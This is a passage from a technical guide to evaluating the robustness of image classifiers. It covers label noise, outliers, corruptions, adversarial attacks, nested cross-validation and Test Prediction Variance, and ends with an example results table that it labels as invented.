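| Disturbance | Retrain? | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Yes | Share of training labels flipped | Accuracy on clean test labels |
| Planted outliers | Yes | Number of outliers | Share of test predictions that change |
| Single examples removed | Yes | Examples, ordered by their effect | Share of test predictions that change |
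| Random corruption | No | Size of the corruption | Accuracy, averaged over random draws |
| Adversarial perturbation | No | Perturbation limit ε | Accuracy under the strongest attack found |

For the label test, the office might flip 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the training labels. Each set of flipped labels should include all the smaller sets, so that the curve reflects the amount of noise rather than the choice of pictures. Both recipes should train on the same flipped labels. Each selected label must change to a different class. If the office assigns classes at random in a ten-class problem, about a tenth of the new labels will be correct, and flipping 20% of the labels will make only about 18% of them wrong.

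It helps to report how many of the flipped labels the model fits, as well as its accuracy. A model can lose little accuracy either because it doesn't fit the wrong labels or because it memorises them without much effect on other pictures. In the second case, it may still be fragile near the mislabelled examples, which the adversarial test can check.

The test labels have to stay clean. If the office flipped 40% of them too, a classifier that still got 90% of the true labels right would score only about 54%, making it look much less accurate than it is. Genuine mistakes in the test labels are harder to avoid, and they can favour a model that has learned the annotators' habits. To correct the comparison between the two models, the office only has to recheck pictures on which they disagree, because any other correction changes both scores equally. The person rechecking them shouldn't know which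 model gave which answer. To measure each model's accuracy, and not just the difference between them, the office also has to check the remaining pictures, or at least a random sample of them.

The natural measure of robustness to outliers is the share of test predictions that differ between a classifier trained with them and one trained without them. Retraining with a new random seed also changes some predictions. Two of D'Amour and colleagues' ImageNet networks, trained with different seeds, disagreed on about a quarter of the pictures. The office therefore needs a baseline from pairs of runs that differ only in the seed. If a new seed changes 4.0% of predictions on average, and a new seed plus five outliers changes 5.5%, the outliers account for about 1.5 percentage points.

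Mislabelled clouds and genuine salt lakes need separate tests, because a small change is clearly good only for the mislabelled pictures. For rare but correctly labelled pictures, such as the salt lakes, the office should also measure accuracy on new pictures of the same type.

Removing every picture in turn would take thousands of training runs. It takes less compute to remove only 25 pictures that look suspicious and 25 chosen at random, or to train on random subsets, as Feldman and Zhang did. Giving a picture zero weight in the loss, instead of deleting it, keeps the others in the same order, which reduces irrelevant variation. The report should include the largest effect as well as the median, since one picture with an unusually strong influence may not show up in an average.

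### Changing the test inputs

The remaining tests don't change the trained classifiers. To test robustness to random corruptions, the office adds noise, blur or haze of increasing strength to the test pictures, using the same random draws for both classifiers. It plots accuracy against strength separately for each type of corruption, because a model can tolerate one and fail on another. Using several draws per picture makes the results depend less on chance, but ten noisy versions of each of 200 pictures still represent only 200 scenes. For a language model, paraphrased instructions can serve as the corruptions.

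For adversarial perturbations, the office has to state both the size limit and how it measures size. *It Is All About Data*, a survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), lists the number of values changed and the sum of the absolute changes as measures, besides overall length and the largest change to any value. The same perturbation can look tiny by one measure and large by another. For example, changing all 53,248 values of a EuroSAT picture by 1/255 of their range gives a size of about 0.004 by largest change and 0.9 by length.

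The survey also distinguishes the error rate at a fixed perturbation limit from the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The mean of the smallest perturbations can be misleading. Suppose one classifier fails at size 3 on every picture, while another fails at size 1 on half the pictures and at size 9 on the rest. The second has the higher mean, 5 compared with 3, but an adversary with a limit of 2 can fool it on half the pictures and can't fool the first on any. The full curve of accuracy against the limit ε shows both differences.

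### Weak attacks and changed labels

An attack that fails doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better attack might succeed. In the simulations of *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang could find the worst perturbation by trying a dense grid of shifts because the models had only one input. For a satellite picture, even three shifts per input value would give 3^53,248 combinations. Attacks therefore search only a small part of the possibilities, so the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper limit on the accuracy under the worst perturbations.

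Most attacks on networks, such as projected gradient descent, follow the gradient of the loss. They fail if the gradient is uninformative. For example, a layer that rounds each pixel to black or white has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack finds nothing even if the network isn't robust. If only one of two classifiers has such a layer, a gradient attack could make the less robust one look more robust. The office should also run the attacks Xiong and colleagues describe, which don't use gradients.

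Several results would suggest that an attack is too weak:

- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps or starts from more random points.
- An attack with full access to the network does worse than one that sees only its answers.
- Random noise within the same limit causes more errors than the attack.
- Accuracy stays high even when ε is large enough to turn any picture into any other.

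When a test uses several attacks, a picture should count as robustly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. Two attacks that each cause errors on 30% of the pictures could together cause errors on up to 60%.

An attack can also change a picture so much that its original label is no longer correct. If a forest picture and a lake picture are a distance of 0.8 apart, an adversary with a limit of 0.4 can turn both into the same picture halfway between them. No classifier can give the right answer for both, so we learn little about the classifier from an error there. Half the smallest distance between differently labelled pictures is therefore a useful warning level for the attack limit ε, although the true class may change at a smaller ε. The office should show a sample of perturbed pictures to people who haven't seen the originals and report how many they label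 correctly.

Haze poses a different problem. The ground under thick haze is still forest, so the label remains true, but the picture may no longer contain enough information to identify it. Human accuracy on the same hazy pictures gives a rough idea of what is achievable. (It may be too low a target if the classifier uses infrared bands that people can't see.)

### Robustness among initially correct cases

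Accuracy under attack partly repeats ordinary accuracy, because only pictures that a model classifies correctly to begin with can count as correct under attack. This gives

$$A(\varepsilon)=A(0)\times S(\varepsilon),$$

where A(0) is ordinary accuracy, A(ε) is accuracy under attack, and S(ε) is the share of initially correct pictures that remain correct. A model with 90% accuracy and a survival rate of 60% scores 54% under attack. So does a model with 80% accuracy and a survival rate of 67.5%. Across a collection of models with very different accuracies, A(ε) may therefore rise with A(0) even if S(ε) doesn't.

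Reporting the failure rate among initially correct pictures, 1 − S(ε), removes this direct dependence. The equation doesn't hold exactly for random corruptions, because noise can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. The office should count those corrected answers separately.

Comparing failure rates can also mislead, because each model's rate covers only the pictures it initially got right. Suppose a weak classifier gets 50 of 100 pictures right, all of them easy, and 45 survive an attack. A better classifier gets the same 50 right, and 45 survive, but it also gets 40 harder ones right, and 20 of those survive. Its failure rate is 28%, compared with 10% for the weak classifier, even though it does at least as well on both groups of pictures.

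This distortion is usually small when two models are about equally accurate, which is another reason to match accuracy first. The office can also compare failure rates on the pictures that both models initially get right. With two models that are 90% accurate and d = 5%, these make up 87.5% of the test set. This comparison leaves out pictures that only one model initially gets right, so the office should still report A(0) and A(ε) for the whole set.

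### Choosing settings when data are scarce

Every recipe has settings, such as the weight decay, learning rate and stopping time. If the office tries many settings and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 60% on noisy pictures, and the office tests each on 200 of them. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 66% on average. A smaller bias remains when the settings fail on the same pictures.

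For this reason, a stress test used to choose the settings can't also provide the final result. The office can divide its test pictures into a tuning part and a final part. If it wants to know how the classifier handles unfamiliar disturbances, the final part should also include corruptions not used in training or tuning. Good results on Gaussian noise after tuning on Gaussian noise don't show how the classifier handles haze.

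With 500 labelled pictures in total, setting aside a large final test set would leave too few for training. Nested cross-validation uses the same pictures for different purposes at different times:

1. Divide the 500 pictures into five parts of 100. Hold out one part for testing.
2. Divide the other 400 into five parts of 80. For each setting, train on four of these parts and validate on the fifth, rotating until each has served once.
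3. Choose the setting with the best average validation score, retrain on all 400 pictures and test on the 100 that were held out.
4. Repeat with each of the five parts as the test set.

With 20 settings, this takes 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 training runs. Each picture is used for testing once, on a model whose training and settings it did not influence. Near-duplicates and pictures of the same scene have to stay in the same part, or memorisation will raise the test score. For the disturbance tests, flipped labels and outliers should be added only to the 400 pictures used for training and validation.

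The result measures how well the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, works with 400 pictures, not how well one particular classifier works. The chosen settings may differ between the five rounds. To get a final classifier, the office repeats the selection on all 500 pictures. The usual confidence interval for 500 test cases will be somewhat too narrow because the five classifiers share much of their training data.

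Bouthillier and colleagues favour a related method, which is to draw a training set of the original size with replacement and test on the pictures left out. With 500 pictures, about 184 are left out on average. This method suits comparisons of accuracy better than tests of memorisation, because some training pictures appear several times, and a wrong label drawn three times has three times the weight.

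The stopping time should depend on the property that matters. In Peng and Yang's fuel-economy experiment with two inputs, adversarial error was lowest at pass 20 and standard error at pass 30. An office concerned with both could record clean and adversarial accuracy on the validation pictures after each pass, then choose the most robust version among those within 1 point of the best clean accuracy. It should set that rule in advance. All the final results for a classifier must come from the same stopping point, because no single version has both the best accuracy from pass 30 and the best robustness from pass 20.

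### Test Prediction Variance

A measure that needs no test set would be valuable when labels are scarce. Arpit (2025), in *TPV*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes Test Prediction Variance for this purpose. It measures how much a trained model's outputs change when its weights change slightly:

$$\text{TPV}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\delta w}\big[\|f_{w+\delta w}(x)-f_w(x)\|^2\big]\approx\mathrm{Tr}(HC).$$

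Here f_w(x) is the output for input x with weights w, and δw is a small random change to the weights with mean zero. The matrix H describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight and combination of weights, and C describes how large the weight changes are and how they vary together. The trace, Tr, sums the diagonal entries of their product. For a model with a single weight and output wx, H is the average of x². If that average is 4 and the weight changes have a variance of 0.01, the TPV is 0.04.

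Sources of the weight changes include wrong labels during further training, randomness in gradient descent and the rounding of weights to save memory. To estimate the effect of label noise, Arpit starts from the trained network and records its outputs on the training inputs. He adds small random errors to those outputs, trains a copy of the network briefly towards the altered values, and measures how far its outputs move. Averaging over several repetitions gives the TPV. The procedure uses no test inputs or labels. Dropout and batch normalization have to stay in prediction mode, the order of the examples should be the same in every repetition, and the training loss has to fall.

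Arpit proves that, if the weight changes are equally large in all directions, the TPV on training inputs approaches the TPV on new inputs as networks become very wide and datasets grow. The two values can agree even when the network generalizes badly. In experiments with 324 artificial set-ups and 1,000 training examples, the values were close even for networks one neuron wide. With 10 training examples, they often differed greatly. The office has 500 pictures, which is between these sizes, so it should compare the two values using some unlabelled new pictures.

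TPV can also help choose between training settings. Arpit fine-tuned four pretrained networks on pet photographs with 10% of labels corrupted, using five combinations of settings for each. Within each network, settings with lower TPV on the training inputs consistently had higher validation accuracy. The relation was weaker across networks. It also reverses when a model fits the training data poorly. Strong regularization keeps lowering TPV while test error rises, because a model that has learned little also reacts little to noise.

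If the copy fits the added errors exactly, its outputs on the training inputs change by exactly those errors, so TPV measured there is the same for every interpolating model. In the earlier linear example with 10,000 irrelevant features, label errors with a variance of 0.25 give the minimum-norm interpolator a TPV of 0.25 on its training inputs but only about 0.005 on new ones. Arpit therefore recommends adding small errors and stopping training before the copy fits them.

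Even a perfect estimate of TPV would not replace the tests of input perturbations. If the irrelevant features in the linear example were a tenth as large, the interpolator's TPV on new inputs would still be about 0.005, but its worst output change would be ten times as large. Arpit leaves changes in the input distribution to future work. TPV also can't replace held-out accuracy, because it measures how much predictions vary, not whether they are right. It also assumes small weight changes, which may not hold for a large outlier or a high rate of wrong labels. TPV is most useful for narrowing the list of settings before the office uses its test labels.

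### A filled-in results table

The table shows what a complete report might look like for two models, A and B. The models and all the numbers are invented. Both models are tested on the same 1,200 pictures with checked labels, and on 60 of these, one model is right and the other is wrong. The 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −0.9 to +1.2 points, which is within the chosen margin of 2 points. The rows that involve retraining give averages over 50 runs, and the attack rows use the worst result from several attacks for each picture.

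A would suit an office that expects careless labelling and noisy sensors, while B would suit one that worries about deliberate manipulation or a few very odd training examples. Held-out accuracy is not a reason to prefer either.

| Test (invented results) | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 90.1% | 89.9% | Tie |
| Accuracy after training with 10% of labels flipped | 88% | 84% | A |
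| Accuracy after training with 20% of labels flipped | 85% | 77% | A |
| Predictions changed by five planted outliers, beyond the seed baseline | 2.4% | 0.7% | B |
| Largest change from removing one example, beyond the seed baseline | 1.6% | 0.5% | B |
| Accuracy with moderate sensor noise | 87% | 82% | A |
| Accuracy with strong sensor noise | 79% | 66% | A |
| Accuracy under attack, each value changed by up to 1/255 | 31% | 52% | B |
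| Accuracy under attack, each value changed by up to 2/255 | 6% | 24% | B |
| Failures under the 1/255 attack among initially correct pictures | 66% | 42% | B |
| Same, among the 1,050 pictures both models initially get right | 66% | 42% | B |
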